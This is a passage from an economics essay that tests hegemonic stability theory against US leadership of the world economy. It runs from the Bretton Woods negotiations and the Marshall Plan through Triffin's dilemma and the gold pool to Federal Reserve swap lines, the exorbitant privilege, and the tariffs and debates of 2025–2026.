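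Clayton and colleagues assume in their model that the hegemon can make a binding promise, but they don't explain what would make it keep that promise. A rule protects other countries only if the hegemon would lose more than it could gain by breaking it. That loss may come from other countries withdrawing, but withdrawal takes years, and a government that wants concessions before its next election may not care about it. Clayton and colleagues suggest that weaker commitment to the old rules helps explain why China under Xi Jinping and the United States under Donald Trump have used economic threats on a much larger scale than their predecessors. They also point to the growing importance of finance and information technology, where large systems are hard to replace. Washington's tariffs of 2025 and 2026 and its controls on chip exports put pressure on countries that depended on American markets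 or technology.

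## The United States and the postwar economic institutions, 1944 to 1971

At the end of the Second World War the United States held about 60 per cent of the world's monetary gold and made most of the machinery that other countries needed for rebuilding. Keohane judged its lead greater than any Britain had enjoyed. The period from 1944 to 1971 is therefore a useful test of the theory that a stable world economy depends on one dominant country.

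The postwar economic institutions are a less independent test of hegemonic leadership theory than they look. Cohen (2008), in *International Political Economy*, notes that Kindleberger, Gilpin and Krasner all wrote within a few years of the collapse of the postwar monetary system. A theory drawn partly from a case will fit that case. It is more informative to ask of each institution what the United States contributed, what it got in return, and whether anyone else could have contributed instead.

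### Keynes's plan and White's

In July 1944 delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to set up the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Governments promised to fix their exchange rates, mostly against the dollar, and the United States sold gold to foreign governments at $35 an ounce. A country that ran short of foreign currency could borrow from the Fund, so it had less need to devalue or cut its imports.

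British and American officials had settled most of the terms before the Bretton Woods conference, and they had different concerns. John Maynard Keynes, who advised the British Treasury, feared a return of the gold standard's one-sided pressure on countries losing gold. Britain also owed its wartime suppliers far more in sterling than its gold could cover. Harry Dexter White of the American Treasury worried more about unstable exchange rates and about trading blocs that shut out American exports, above all the sterling bloc, whose members traded and kept their reserves in pounds.

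Keynes proposed an international clearing bank that would let each country overdraw its account up to a limit whenever it chose. The limits totaled $26 billion, including $23 billion for countries other than the United States. If those countries had spent their full overdrafts on American goods, the United States would have shipped $23 billion of exports and received only a balance at the clearing bank in return. White proposed a fund of $5 billion, with $2 billion from the United States, that would decide whether to lend. *Hegemonic Stability Theories of the International Monetary System* compares both plans with the agreement that followed.

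| | Keynes's plan | White's plan | Agreement of 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total resources | $26 billion | $5 billion | $8.8 billion |
| Most the United States could have to provide | $23 billion | $2 billion | $2.75 billion |
| Who decides on a loan | The borrower, up to its limit | The Fund | Unclear until 1948, then the Fund |
| Pressure on countries with surpluses | A charge on their balances | Others may restrict purchases from them if their currency runs short | As in White's plan |

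The agreement lay less than a fifth of the way from White's figure to Keynes's in total resources, and less than a twentieth of the way in American exposure. The Americans expected to be the creditors, so they paid for roughly the amount of insurance that suited them and left the others wanting more, as the largest member does in Olson's theory.

No other country could have replaced the United States as the main lender in 1944. Keynes's plan formally spread the lending across every member with a surplus, but only the United States had goods to spare on a large scale. Britain would have been one of the first borrowers.

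### Votes and British concessions

Each member of the Fund had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, the sum it subscribed. Under the quotas drawn up at Bretton Woods, the United States had 27,750 of the 99,000 votes, or 28 per cent, and Britain had 13 per cent. Changing the quotas or the Fund's constitution required four fifths of the votes, so the United States could block either change on its own, while Britain could do so only if most of the Commonwealth voted with it. The Soviet Union then stayed out, which raised every other member's share. The United States had paid for most of UNRRA even though it could be outvoted there, and it did not repeat that arrangement in the Fund.

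Britain still won substantial concessions. The Americans first wanted the Fund to be able to veto any change in a country's exchange rate, and later proposed requiring approval by members with 80 per cent of the votes. The final agreement instead let a country devalue, without objection from the Fund, to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term that nobody defined. The Fund treated an exchange-rate change as unauthorized only once.

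White had also wanted members to give up all controls on foreign currency within six months of joining or of the end of the war. Britain secured the right to keep controls on capital movements, as long as payments for trade became unrestricted. This compromise protected Britain against a rush by foreigners to convert their wartime sterling into dollars, and gave American exporters some protection against a closed sterling bloc.

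Eichengreen finds it curious, on a simple version of hegemonic stability theory, that Britain got so much when it was damaged by war and dependent on American money. He suggests that the Americans also wanted an agreement, and wanted it during the war, when enemy countries were excluded from the negotiations and occupied allies had little part in them. The Americans therefore had no other country to play off against Britain, which was also in effect arguing for all the other countries that expected to borrow.

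The agreement stated that a member "shall be entitled" to buy currency from the Fund, which was close to the free access Britain had asked for. In 1948 the Fund's executive directors weakened this concession by claiming the right to attach conditions, and the conditions grew stricter the more a country borrowed. The voting shares that members had accepted in 1944 therefore mattered most after the negotiations ended.

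### The British loan

Britain needed money before the Fund was ready to lend. In December 1945 the United States agreed to lend it $3.75 billion at 2 per cent interest, repayable over fifty years from 1951. Keynes, who led the British negotiators, had hoped for a gift. In return, Britain promised that within a year of the loan taking effect, foreigners who earned sterling through trade could exchange it for dollars. The Americans wanted this concession most, because it would open the sterling bloc to their exports.

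Britain made sterling convertible into dollars on 15 July 1947, as it had promised, and suspended convertibility on 20 August. Holders of sterling wanted American goods, so they exchanged their pounds for dollars as fast as they could, and Britain's dollars ran down within weeks. Eichengreen notes that Britain had restored convertibility at American insistence, and that the attempt failed partly because the United States would not provide enough money to defend the pound. The United States had attached a condition to its loan that Britain could not meet, and enforcing it used up much of the loan.

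Canada also lent Britain $1.25 billion, about a tenth of its annual national income, whereas the American loan came to less than 2 per cent of American income. Olson's theory would lead one to expect the smaller country to wait for the larger one to pay, but much of the benefit from Canada's loan went to Canada itself because its farmers and manufacturers depended heavily on British customers.

### What the Marshall Plan bought

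By 1947 Western Europe was importing far more than it could pay for, with a deficit of about $9 billion a year. Crafts (2011), in *The Marshall Plan*, reports that the United States transferred $12.5 billion from 1948 to 1951, averaging a little over 1 per cent of American national product and about 2 per cent of the recipients'. The United States had already sent about $13 billion between July 1945 and the end of 1947, so the plan continued a large flow of aid under new terms.

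The Americans shipped goods, mostly food at first, and the receiving government deposited their value in its own currency in an account called a counterpart fund, which it could spend only with American approval. Each shipment therefore gave Washington two chances to influence policy, first when it sent the goods and again when the government wanted to spend the money. France, Italy and West Germany used most of their funds to increase production, while Britain used 97 per cent of its fund to pay off government debt.

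Economists who have measured the Marshall Plan's direct effect on growth find it small. If all the aid had gone into investment, it would have raised investment by 2 per cent of output. Europe's capital stock was worth roughly two years' output, so capital would have grown about 1 percentage point faster each year. By the usual rule of thumb, 1 per cent more capital gives about 0.35 per cent more output, so the aid could have added at most about a third of a percentage point to annual growth. Using data on how recipients actually behaved, Barry Eichengreen and Marc Uzan estimated in 1992 that each dollar of aid raised investment by about 36 cents, but that this investment was unusually productive. They put the effect on growth at a similar 0.3 percentage points a year, or only about 1 per cent of income in total by 1951.

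These averages could understate the aid's importance if it relieved particular shortages, because a steelworks can't produce anything without coal. But Western Europe got only about 7 per cent of its coal from America, and J. Bradford DeLong and Eichengreen calculated that losing all of it would have cut output by at most 3 per cent. American coal relieved hardship, but European industry would have kept running without it.

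The aid may have done more through its influence on governments. In France and Italy, employers and workers were fighting over who should bear the cost of ending inflation, and each had reason to hold out, hoping the other would give in. Aid worth 2 per cent of income made giving in less painful. Crafts considers this plausible but hard to prove.

The United States had less bargaining power than the size of its aid would suggest. It wanted moderate governments in France and Italy to survive, so it had to release their counterpart funds whatever economic policies they followed. It made no serious attempt to talk Britain out of nationalizing industries. Olson's doubt about threats by the largest member applies here, since the Americans could not cut off an ally's aid without damaging the stability they were paying for.

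### A payments union that discriminated against its sponsor

European countries short of dollars could not freely exchange their currencies, so each pair of countries had to keep its trade roughly in balance. Suppose France wants to buy goods worth 100 from Belgium, Belgium 100 from Italy, and Italy 100 from France, but each seller wants to buy only 40 in return. If every pair has to balance, each country buys 40 from each of the others, and total trade is 240. If the three can set their surpluses against their deficits, each buys 140 and sells 140, so total trade is 420 and no country needs dollars to settle its account.

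The European Payments Union, which began in 1950, let each country receiving Marshall aid settle one balance with the union instead of a separate one with each partner, and borrow if it was temporarily in deficit. Some members might have stayed in deficit year after year at the others' expense, but American aid covered much of that risk. The United States had set aside about $1.5 billion of Marshall aid to support payments among the Europeans, and it acted as the union's main long-term creditor.

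The Europeans could have run a clearing system of this kind without the Americans, because setting debts against one another costs almost nothing. They would have had much more trouble finding a member willing to lend to the habitual debtors, so the United States paid for that credit, the only part of the system that no European country wanted to supply.

By 1958, when the European Payments Union ended, trade among its members was 2.3 times its 1950 level, and Crafts cites a statistical study that attributes a large part of this growth to the union. The union also brought West Germany back as Europe's main supplier of machinery. By one estimate, economic integration had raised European incomes by nearly 20 per cent by the mid-1970s. That is much larger than any effect found for Marshall Plan aid itself, but only part of it is due to the Americans. Most of these countries could soon have freed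 their trade in other ways as their dollar earnings recovered, and Spain, outside both the plan and the union, freed its trade later.

Members of the union lowered their barriers to one another's goods while keeping them against American ones. Washington had originally wanted a European customs union and early convertibility into dollars, but it accepted this discrimination, partly because it barely reduced American exports at first. If Europeans had $5 billion to spend in America, they would spend all of it with or without import controls. The controls affected only which American goods they bought and how much they bought from each other. American negotiators had recognized this in 1944, when they wrote the rule allowing members of the Fund to restrict purchases from a country whose currency had run short. No country ever invoked the rule, because Marshall aid eased the shortage of dollars.

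The argument weakens for the 1950s, when Europeans had dollars to spare and began to save them as reserves. Controls that kept out American cars then did reduce American sales. The United States tolerated the controls for several more years, accepting lost exports in return for a more united and prosperous Western Europe, which it wanted for reasons beyond trade.

### Trade rules without a trade organization

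The Americans also hoped for a trade counterpart to the Fund. In March 1948 more than fifty countries signed a charter in Havana for an International Trade Organization (ITO), with rules on employment, investment and commodity prices as well as tariffs. American protectionists disliked its aims, and many free traders disliked its long list of exceptions. Congress never voted on the charter, and in December 1950 the Truman administration stopped seeking its approval.

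The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) stood in for the failed International Trade Organization for 47 years, although the 23 countries that signed it in October 1947 had meant it to be temporary. President Truman could join without asking Congress because a 1945 law let him cut tariffs by up to half in return for cuts abroad. The first round of talks produced about 45,000 tariff reductions, covering roughly a fifth of world trade.

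Under GATT's central rule, most-favoured-nation treatment, a member that lowered a tariff for one member had to lower it for all. Each reduction was therefore a collective good within the group, and every member could wait for others to bargain for it. The negotiators limited this problem by having each country ask mainly for cuts on goods it was the principal supplier of. If Belgium sold a country most of its imported glass, Belgium stood to gain enough from a lower glass tariff that it would offer a tariff cut of its own in exchange, and smaller sellers of glass benefited without offering anything. In Olson's terms, the exporters of each product were something like a small privileged group, and the member that offered a cut to obtain the reduction varied from one product to the next.

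GATT depended less on American generosity than the Marshall Plan did. The United States opened its market and received tariff cuts in return, though many of these were worth little until its partners could afford more American goods. No other country could have offered as large a market, but smaller groups could still have exchanged tariff cuts among themselves, as Britain and the Commonwealth had done in the 1930s through preferences that excluded the United States.

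### Why the Americans paid

Crafts reports the view that Congress would never have approved the Marshall Plan without the Cold War. The timing supports this, since the communist seizure of power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 ensured a large majority. But White was working on his plan in 1942, when the Soviet Union was an ally, and the 1944 quotas included $1.2 billion for the Soviet Union. The rivalry therefore can't explain why the Americans wanted the Fund, though it helps explain why, a few years later, they gave away several times as much as the Fund could ever have required of them.

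The case that the United States acted from economic self-interest is strongest for Bretton Woods and the British loan, in which American negotiators pressed hard for access to sterling markets. It is weaker for the Marshall Plan. Some historians have argued that the aid was a way to sustain American exports, which exceeded imports by $10.1 billion in 1947. The aid did benefit farmers and exporters at taxpayers' expense, but paying for its own exports makes a country as a whole richer only if the workers who make them would otherwise be idle, and American unemployment was below 4 per cent in both 1947 and 1948.

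Through Congress, domestic politics did much to determine which collective goods the United States supplied and in what form. Exporters and farm interests supported the Marshall Plan because Europe received goods rather than cash. Labour unions came to support it after Congress required American dockers to load the goods onto American ships. Such groups could also defeat a proposal that suited the country as a whole, and no comparable group stood to gain a great deal from the International Trade Organization (ITO).

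The plan also had conditions. Historians who see American policy as more coercive emphasize that the United States used the aid to get trade concessions for West Germany and to give the Fund a say over European exchange rates. But these demands suited most of Europe in the long run, and the United States did not require repayment of most of the aid. If this was coercion, it was much milder than Gilpin's comparison with a government taxing its citizens suggests.

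### Triffin's dilemma

The shortage of dollars did not last. Marshall aid and military spending in the Korean War sent dollars abroad, and the American trade surplus fell to $2.6 billion by 1952. After that, more dollars regularly left the United States than came back. Other countries welcomed them because governments with fixed exchange rates need reserves to defend their currencies, and they want more reserves as their trade grows. Between 1949 and 1958 the world's reserves grew by 29 per cent. Dollars made up about half of the increase and gold less than a third.

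The economist Robert Triffin saw a flaw in this as early as 1947 and made it famous in *Gold and the Dollar Crisis* (1961). Foreign governments held dollars because they could exchange them for gold at $35 an ounce. Gold production could not keep up with governments' demand for new reserves, so dollars had to make up the difference. Suppose the leading country has gold worth 20 units of its currency and foreign governments hold 10 units. If their holdings grow by 10 per cent a year while the gold stays the same, they exceed the gold in the eighth year. The country can then no longer redeem them all, which exposes it to a run.

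The leader can prevent this by sending less of its currency abroad, but then other countries run short of reserves and may cut their imports to get more. Economists call this the Triffin dilemma. By 1965 the dollar claims of foreign governments were larger than the American gold stock.

At $70 an ounce, the United States could have redeemed twice as many dollars with its existing gold. But governments that had trusted the old price would have lost half their dollars' value in gold and would have had reason to expect it to happen again. They might then have asked for gold sooner.

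American officials insisted on a role for gold at Bretton Woods. According to Eichengreen, the British would have been happy to do without it, provided that Keynes's clearing bank rather than the United States controlled the supply of reserves. The Americans feared that the clearing bank would cause inflation, and they were reluctant to make gold less important when they owned most of it. Because they rejected the clearing bank, through which all the members would have created reserves together, the United States was left to create the reserves itself.

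Kindleberger thought the alarm was overdone. In a 1966 essay with Emile Despres and Walter Salant, he argued that the United States was acting as a bank for the world, taking short-term deposits from Europeans and making long-term investments in return. A bank always owes its depositors more than it keeps in its vault, so the ratio of dollars to gold did not prove weakness. But a bank needs either its depositors' trust or a lender of last resort, and the United States had no larger lender to turn to.

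### The gold pool

From 1961 the United States shared the cost of keeping gold at $35 an ounce with Britain, West Germany, France, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Bordo, Monnet and Naef (2019), in *The Gold Pool (1961–1968) and the Fall of the Bretton Woods System*, call this probably the most ambitious case of central bank cooperation in history. The eight countries sold gold in London when private buyers pushed up the price and bought it when the price fell. The United States took half of the profits and losses, and the other seven shared the rest.

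The other members of the gold pool were paying to support the dollar because they valued fixed exchange rates too. But each could have gained by quietly exchanging its dollars for gold while the price held. In 1965 the French government decided to convert about $300 million, and it left the pool two years later. It accused the United States of exporting inflation and of using its position to buy foreign companies and fight in Vietnam on credit. West Germany, another member, promised in 1967 not to convert any more dollars into gold after the United States threatened to reduce its troops in Europe.

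Bordo and colleagues trace the pool's collapse to sterling. Central banks also held pounds as reserves, and dealers regarded the pound as the dollar's first line of defence. When Britain devalued in November 1967, speculators concluded the dollar might be next and bought gold. Bordo and colleagues add that inflationary American policies had already weakened confidence in the dollar. President Johnson had fought the Vietnam War for several years without raising taxes to pay for it.

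Between the devaluation and 15 March 1968, when the London gold market closed, the pool sold about $3 billion of gold, of which $2.2 billion was American. The members then stopped selling to private buyers and let the market price rise. They kept trading gold with one another at $35 an ounce, which could last only as long as few governments asked for gold.

Cooperation had delayed the crisis but had not removed its cause. A pool of eight central banks could absorb a burst of speculation more easily than the United States could alone, but it did not slow the growth of dollar claims. It also gave the other seven members no control over the American budget, which had become one of the main reasons for doubting the dollar.

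### August 1971

On 15 August 1971 President Nixon stopped selling gold to foreign governments. The American gold stock had fallen to about $10 billion, less than half its level in 1949, and foreign governments held dollar claims several times as large. With so little gold, the United States could have defended the price of $35 an ounce only by raising interest rates and cutting spending until other countries wanted dollars again. Unemployment was around 6 per cent, and Nixon faced an election the following year.

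Earlier presidents had accepted some of this discipline. When gold rose above the official price in London in 1960, the Eisenhower administration cut the number of soldiers' families living abroad and required countries receiving development aid to spend it on American goods. From 1963 the government taxed or restricted investment abroad. These measures were a real but modest burden of running the system. By 1971 keeping the system going could have meant a recession, which Nixon would not accept. Similarly, the largest member in the worked example keeps buying as its gain shrinks, then stops all at once.

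### Whether leadership used up American strength

Eichengreen concludes that a hegemon's willingness to stabilize the system tends to undermine its ability to keep doing so. He describes two ways this could happen. In the first, which Triffin identified, supplying more dollar reserves makes the promise to convert them into gold less credible. In the second, the hegemon's role slows its economic growth. Other countries can devalue against the dollar, but the United States cannot easily devalue against them, so the dollar may become too expensive and American exporters may lose sales. The loss becomes permanent if those exporters would have learned to produce more cheaply by producing more.

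The second effect is hard to find in the record. Eichengreen himself notes that nobody has shown that firms learn more from making exports than from making other things. Americans could also have weakened their own position by helping competitors recover, and the size of that effect can be roughly estimated. By the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures, the United States produced 27.3 per cent of the world's output in 1950 and 22.1 per cent in 1973, when Western Europe produced 25.6 per cent. If integration raised European output by 20 per cent, and American help caused all of that gain, the American share in 1973 would have been about 23.1 per cent without that help. Even on this generous assumption, American help to Europe accounts for only about a fifth of the decline. Japan's rapid growth contributed more, and much of the recovery in both places would have happened anyway.

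The effect of Triffin's dilemma is easier to see. The United States had to supply dollars, and by 1965 those dollars exceeded its gold. American inflation was still below 2 per cent then, so bad policy later in the decade can't have caused the shortfall. But the gold price held for six more years, and the run that broke the gold pool came after Britain's devaluation and several years of rising American prices. The dilemma made the system fragile, and American policy helped determine when it broke. A more careful government might have kept the promise to exchange dollars for gold for some years longer, though probably not forever.

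In 1971, the United States lost the ability to promise gold at a fixed price. Foreign governments still kept their dollars through the 1970s and 1980s and bought more, although one would expect from Triffin's reasoning that they would lose interest in dollars they could no longer exchange for gold.

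## The dollar system since 1971 and the American demand for payment

The dollar became more popular as a reserve currency after it lost its link to gold. An article in The Freedom Frequency puts the dollar's share of the world's foreign-currency reserves at 79.7 per cent in 1976, the highest on record. The share fell to 50.6 per cent in 1990, recovered to 71.0 per cent in 1999 and was 56.8 per cent in 2025.

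The break with gold also made the United States better able to lend in a panic, because the Federal Reserve can now create as many dollars as an emergency requires. Other central banks can't create dollars, so in a crisis a French or Japanese bank that owes them may depend on the Federal Reserve.

### How a swap line works

Many banks outside the United States borrow dollars for short periods and lend them for longer ones. If private lenders stop renewing the short loans, these banks must find dollars quickly, perhaps by selling American bonds at whatever price they can get. A swap line lets the Federal Reserve lend to them through their own central bank. *The Fed's Central Bank Swap Lines and FIMA Repo Facility* (Choi, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) describes the process in six steps.

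1. The foreign central bank offers dollars to commercial banks in its own country, which bid for them and put up collateral.
2. It asks the Federal Reserve for the amount it needs, and the two agree on the loan.
3. It sells its own currency to the Federal Reserve for dollars, promises to buy the currency back later at the same exchange rate, and passes the dollars on to the bidders.
4. The commercial banks use the dollars to pay their debts, lend to customers or build up a reserve.
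5. When the loan falls due, they return the dollars and get their collateral back.
6. The foreign central bank repays the Federal Reserve with interest and takes back its own currency.

On 18 March 2020, the European Central Bank drew $36.3 billion for seven days at 0.45 per cent, according to Brookings' *What are Federal Reserve swap lines?* The interest came to about $3.2 million.

The Federal Reserve takes little risk when it swaps currencies with a foreign central bank. Both exchanges happen at the same rate, so it loses nothing if the other currency falls in between. The Federal Reserve's *Central Bank Liquidity Swap Lines* states that the foreign central bank still owes the dollars if a commercial bank fails to repay its loan. The Federal Reserve would lose money only if the foreign central bank defaulted and left it holding a currency that had lost value. The Federal Reserve has reported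 no losses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19*.

The United States also has its own reasons to lend. In March 2020 foreign central banks and governments cut their holdings of Treasury securities (the American government's bonds and bills) by nearly $150 billion, which made it harder for anyone else to sell them. A loan to Tokyo or Frankfurt therefore helps protect the market in which the United States borrows. The cost of this lending has so far been close to zero, and in Olson's terms the largest member's benefit easily exceeds it. In this part of its role, the United States has not carried the undue share of the burden that Kindleberger expected of a leader.

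### Who gets emergency dollars

The Federal Reserve opened lines to 14 central banks in 2007 and 2008, and the same 14 had them in 2020.

| Central banks | Terms in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Canada, euro area, Japan, Switzerland, United Kingdom | Standing lines since 2013, with no fixed limit |
| Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Singapore, South Korea, Sweden | Temporary lines of up to $60 billion each |
| Denmark, New Zealand, Norway | Temporary lines of up to $30 billion each |

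Choi and colleagues put these banks' peak debt at $598 billion in the 2007–09 crisis and $449 billion in May 2020. The Congressional Research Service gives $583 billion for December 2008, and Brookings gives $470 billion for 2020. Japan and the euro area accounted for 82 per cent of the 2020 peak. Canada, Brazil and New Zealand have never drawn on their lines, though an unused line can still calm lenders.

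The loans are excludable, because the Federal Reserve decides who gets a line. It chose large financial centres and a few emerging economies that it regarded as well run and important to world markets. It gave no line to China, India or any African country.

The Federal Reserve can withhold its loans from a country more easily than it can withhold the calm they produce. Studies of the 2007–09 crisis found that borrowing dollars became cheaper first in the currencies with swap lines and then in dollar markets more widely. The evidence from 2020 is mixed. During the worst weeks, currencies with access to a line were under significantly less strain than others. But on the days when the Federal Reserve announced new lines, the currencies that received them did not improve significantly more than the rest. Choi and colleagues warn that it is difficult to isolate the effect of any one measure because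 governments were taking many at the same time. The most likely reading is that countries without a line still benefited from some of the calm, even though they received none of the dollars.

In March 2020 the Federal Reserve also began to lend dollars overnight to foreign central banks against Treasury securities they already owned. Most central banks with an account in New York can apply for this facility, known as FIMA, but it is of little use to a country with few Treasuries. Such a country can turn to the International Monetary Fund. Exante Data's *Fed swap lines during the 2020 global pandemic* found that the Federal Reserve's money arrived faster that year and in much larger amounts than the Fund's.

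The American Treasury has since made more political loans. In October 2025 it gave Argentina a $20 billion swap line shortly before elections that President Javier Milei's party won. Argentina has repaid the money. The Atlantic Council's *What swap, Gulf?* notes that the Treasury's Exchange Stabilization Fund had not lent to a foreign government since 2002, when it provided $1.5 billion for Uruguay. The Treasury secretary can use the fund without asking Congress or the Federal Reserve, but it has only a little over $40 billion in readily usable assets.

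Zawya's *Bessent says Gulf, Asian allies request swap lines* reports that in April 2026, during the war with Iran, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said several Gulf and Asian allies had also asked for swap lines. The United Arab Emirates was among the candidates. Tooze, in *Chartbook 443 "Obscurity to Notoriety*, points out that the Emirates have huge reserves and that there was no general panic like the one in 2008, when swap lines were used. Bessent argued that a line would prevent disorderly sales of American assets, which is also the Federal Reserve's reason for lending. But an official who can lend from a fund at his discretion can also easily use it to reward friends.

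### The exorbitant privilege

In 1965 the French finance minister, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, complained that the dollar's role gave the United States an "exorbitant privilege". Economists now use the phrase for the gap between what Americans earn on foreign assets and what foreigners earn on American assets, which they try to measure.

The United States earns a higher return on its foreign assets than it pays on its foreign liabilities, largely because foreigners hold a great deal of American debt, which is safe and pays little, while Americans hold shares and businesses abroad, which are riskier and pay more. A country that owes 100 in bonds paying 2 a year and owns 100 in foreign shares earning 5 gains 3 a year, even though its assets and debts are equal. In *From World Banker to World Venture Capitalist*, the economists Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Hélène Rey found that the American gap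 in returns widened after the Bretton Woods system collapsed. The Conversable Economist (2016), a blog, reports estimates cited by Gourinchas that put the gap since 1973 at 2.0 to 3.8 percentage points a year.

In a crisis the country loses money on the same arrangement. If the foreign shares fall by 30 per cent and the bonds keep their value, the country still owes 100 but owns only 70. If its currency also rises by 8 per cent, those shares are worth about 65 in its own money. Gourinchas and Rey call this the hegemon's "exorbitant duty". They estimate that in 2007–09 the United States transferred wealth worth about 20 per cent of its annual output to the rest of the world, while the dollar rose 8 per cent in real terms.

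On paper, the transfer of 2007–09 was far larger than the Marshall Plan, which cost a little over 1 per cent of output a year. But Congress voted for the Marshall Plan, whereas the transfer came from changes in market prices that Washington did not choose. Investors who kept their shares could also recover some of the loss when prices rose again. The United States resembles an insurer, which collects a premium in most years and pays out in a few. Its payouts are a sacrifice only if its premiums were too low to cover them, and the long-run estimates suggest that the American premium was ample.

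Economists also dispute the duty itself. *International Capital Markets and Wealth Transfers* (Sauzet 2022) describes a "reserve currency paradox". Because people spend more of their money on goods from their own country, a crisis that makes Americans poorer relative to everyone else should reduce demand for American goods relative to foreign ones and weaken the dollar. In practice, the dollar tends to strengthen. One possible explanation is that a rush for safe assets outweighs the effect of lower spending. Another is that Americans don't become relatively poorer, because foreigners lose as much or more on what they own at home.

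In a study described in WID.world's *The US’ exorbitant privilege has become a rich world privilege* (2024), Gastón Nievas and Alice Sodano conclude that rich countries in general, not just the United States, now enjoy the exorbitant privilege. If so, at least part of the American gain comes from being rich and trusted, and would not disappear if the United States stopped leading.

### Miran's case for payment

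In April 2025 Stephen Miran, then chairman of President Trump's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that other countries owed the United States money for the goods it supplied. Miran (2025), in *CEA Chairman Steve Miran Hudson Institute Event Remarks*, named two "global public goods": American military protection and the dollar assets that other countries use as reserves and in trade. He said Brazil and China can trade easily with each other because both trust the dollar.

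Military protection costs taxpayers money directly, while the dollar system, in his account, hurts American manufacturing. Foreigners want dollars to save and to trade with, and their demand raises the dollar's price, which makes American goods too expensive to sell. He noted that manufacturing employment had fallen by more than a third from its peak and the United States' share of world manufacturing by 40 per cent. He suggested five ways for other countries to contribute. They could accept American tariffs without retaliating, buy more American goods, spend more on defence and on American weapons, build factories in the United States, or "simply write checks to Treasury".

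Miran's argument resembles Olson's complaint about the exploitation of the great by the small, but adds a demand for payment. The goods fit Olson's theory less well. A Treasury bond is a private good, and a foreign government that wants one has to buy it. The dollar payment system is nonrival, but the United States can exclude banks and countries from it and has often done so. The collective good is the general stability that dollar markets provide when they work. Miran also conceded that foreign demand has kept American borrowing rates low, but he did not weigh this benefit against the costs.

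Miran's explanation of the trade deficit is also disputed. Because a country's deficit equals its investment minus its saving, many economists look first at the American government's borrowing. Foreign demand for dollars could still matter, because it makes borrowing cheaper. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *De-reservification, Not De-dollarization* (2026), by Brad Setser and Alex Etra, reports that the world's stock of dollar reserves has hardly changed in ten years. Central bank purchases therefore can't explain why the deficit grew, by Miran's figures, from about 2 per cent of output in Trump's first term to nearly 4 per cent under Joe Biden. Private demand might, and Miran defined the dollar's reserve role broadly enough to include it. Manufacturing's share of employment has also fallen in Germany and Japan, which ran trade surpluses for most of the same period.

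Tariffs can raise money from foreigners only if foreigners bear the cost. Miran argued that they do, because countries with large surpluses have nowhere else to sell, while Americans can buy elsewhere. He said China had paid for the tariffs of 2018 and 2019 through a weaker currency. Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that foreign sellers had barely reduced their prices on the taxed goods, so American buyers had paid nearly all of the tariff. The large country in the earlier grain example gained from its tariff only because foreign sellers cut their prices.

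Even a tariff that foreigners paid would be a poor way to charge for these goods. Each country would pay according to how much it sells to Americans, which may have little to do with how much it relies on the dollar or the American army. Miran expected the revenue to go towards tax cuts and deficit reduction, not towards more of either good. Unlike the fees in the worked example, a tariff does not reward the leader for supplying more, so it is closer to a price for entering the American market than to a contribution towards a shared good.

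### Tariffs, courts and deals

The Trump administration began imposing tariffs under an emergency powers law in February 2025. *Supreme Court Rules Most of Trump's Tariffs Are Illegal* (Popli, 2026) reports that the court struck them down by six votes to three on 20 February 2026. Importers then sought refunds of almost $170 billion. The claimants were American companies, because importers pay the tariffs at the border, whoever bears the cost in the end.

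Trump announced a replacement the same day, a tariff of 10 per cent on most imports under a 1974 law that allows temporary tariffs to address balance-of-payments deficits. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump’s latest 10% tariffs found unlawful by U.S. trade court* (2026) reports that in May a divided court ruled against this tariff too, because the government had cited a trade deficit and the law meant a different kind of deficit. The ruling protected only two companies and the state of Washington. According to ABC News' *Appeals court says U.S. government can keep collecting 10% tariffs for now* (2026), an appeals court ruled in June that collection could continue, and the tariff was due to expire on 24 July.

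In July the government put tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent on imports from most of its main partners, this time saying that they had not dealt with forced labour. *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court* (Moroses, 2026) reports that a group of small businesses is challenging these tariffs too. On 25 November the US Trade Representative proposed further tariffs on 14 economies that it accused of keeping too much manufacturing capacity. The table combines the proposed rates in Wiley Rein's *USTR Announces Affirmative Section 301 Determinations And Proposes New Tariffs* (2026) with the higher alternatives in the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026).

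| Economy | Proposed tariff | Higher rate if talks or commitments fail |
|---|---|---|
| European Union, Japan, Switzerland | 15% | 20% |
| South Korea, Taiwan | 15% | 25% |
| Bangladesh | up to 18% | 20% |
| Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand | up to 18% | 25% |
| Singapore | up to 20% | none listed |
| India | up to 25% | none listed |
| Vietnam | up to 35% | none listed |
| China | up to 10% or 20% | up to 40% |

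These rates include the forced-labour tariffs, so most of the economies would face increases of only 2.5 to 8 percentage points, according to Steptoe's *USTR Releases Its Preliminary Determination In Its Section 301 Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). As of early December 2026, the tariffs were still proposals. The government plans a hearing for 25 January 2027 and could impose them soon afterwards.

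Many of the proposed rates match what each partner had already accepted in a bilateral deal with Washington. The administration has therefore used three different legal grounds in one year to reach roughly the same charges, and none of them was the supply of public goods. The courts have made it slower and more expensive for the president to charge other countries, but they haven't yet stopped him. The second column of rates shows that a government that agreed to 15 per cent can still face 20 or 25 if Washington decides it has not kept its side of the deal.

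In other areas the United States has withdrawn. Trump ordered it to leave the World Health Organization on his first day back in office, complaining that it paid far more than China, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. That month he also ordered American agencies to leave 66 other international bodies. Disease surveillance is much closer to a pure collective good than access to the American market is. The United States has thus been most willing to stop paying for goods it could not charge others for, as one would expect of a country that wants a return on each good it supplies.

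### How other countries have responded

Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister and former head of the central banks of Canada and England, gave the best-known reply at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026. In *‘The Old Order is Not Coming Back’*, Carney (2026) agreed with Miran that the United States had supplied public goods. He said American hegemony had helped provide open sea lanes, a stable financial system and collective security.

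Miran and Carney differ on whether other countries had given anything in return for American leadership. Miran described them as free riders. Carney described a bargain in which they knew that the strongest exempted themselves from the rules when it suited them, but "largely avoided calling out the gaps between rhetoric and reality". On this account, they had given deference, and Washington was now demanding more. "This bargain no longer works," Carney said, and he urged middle powers such as Canada to build something new together. He was speaking for a country that sells most of its exports to the United States, so he had a strong reason to present the old terms as fair and the new ones as intolerable.

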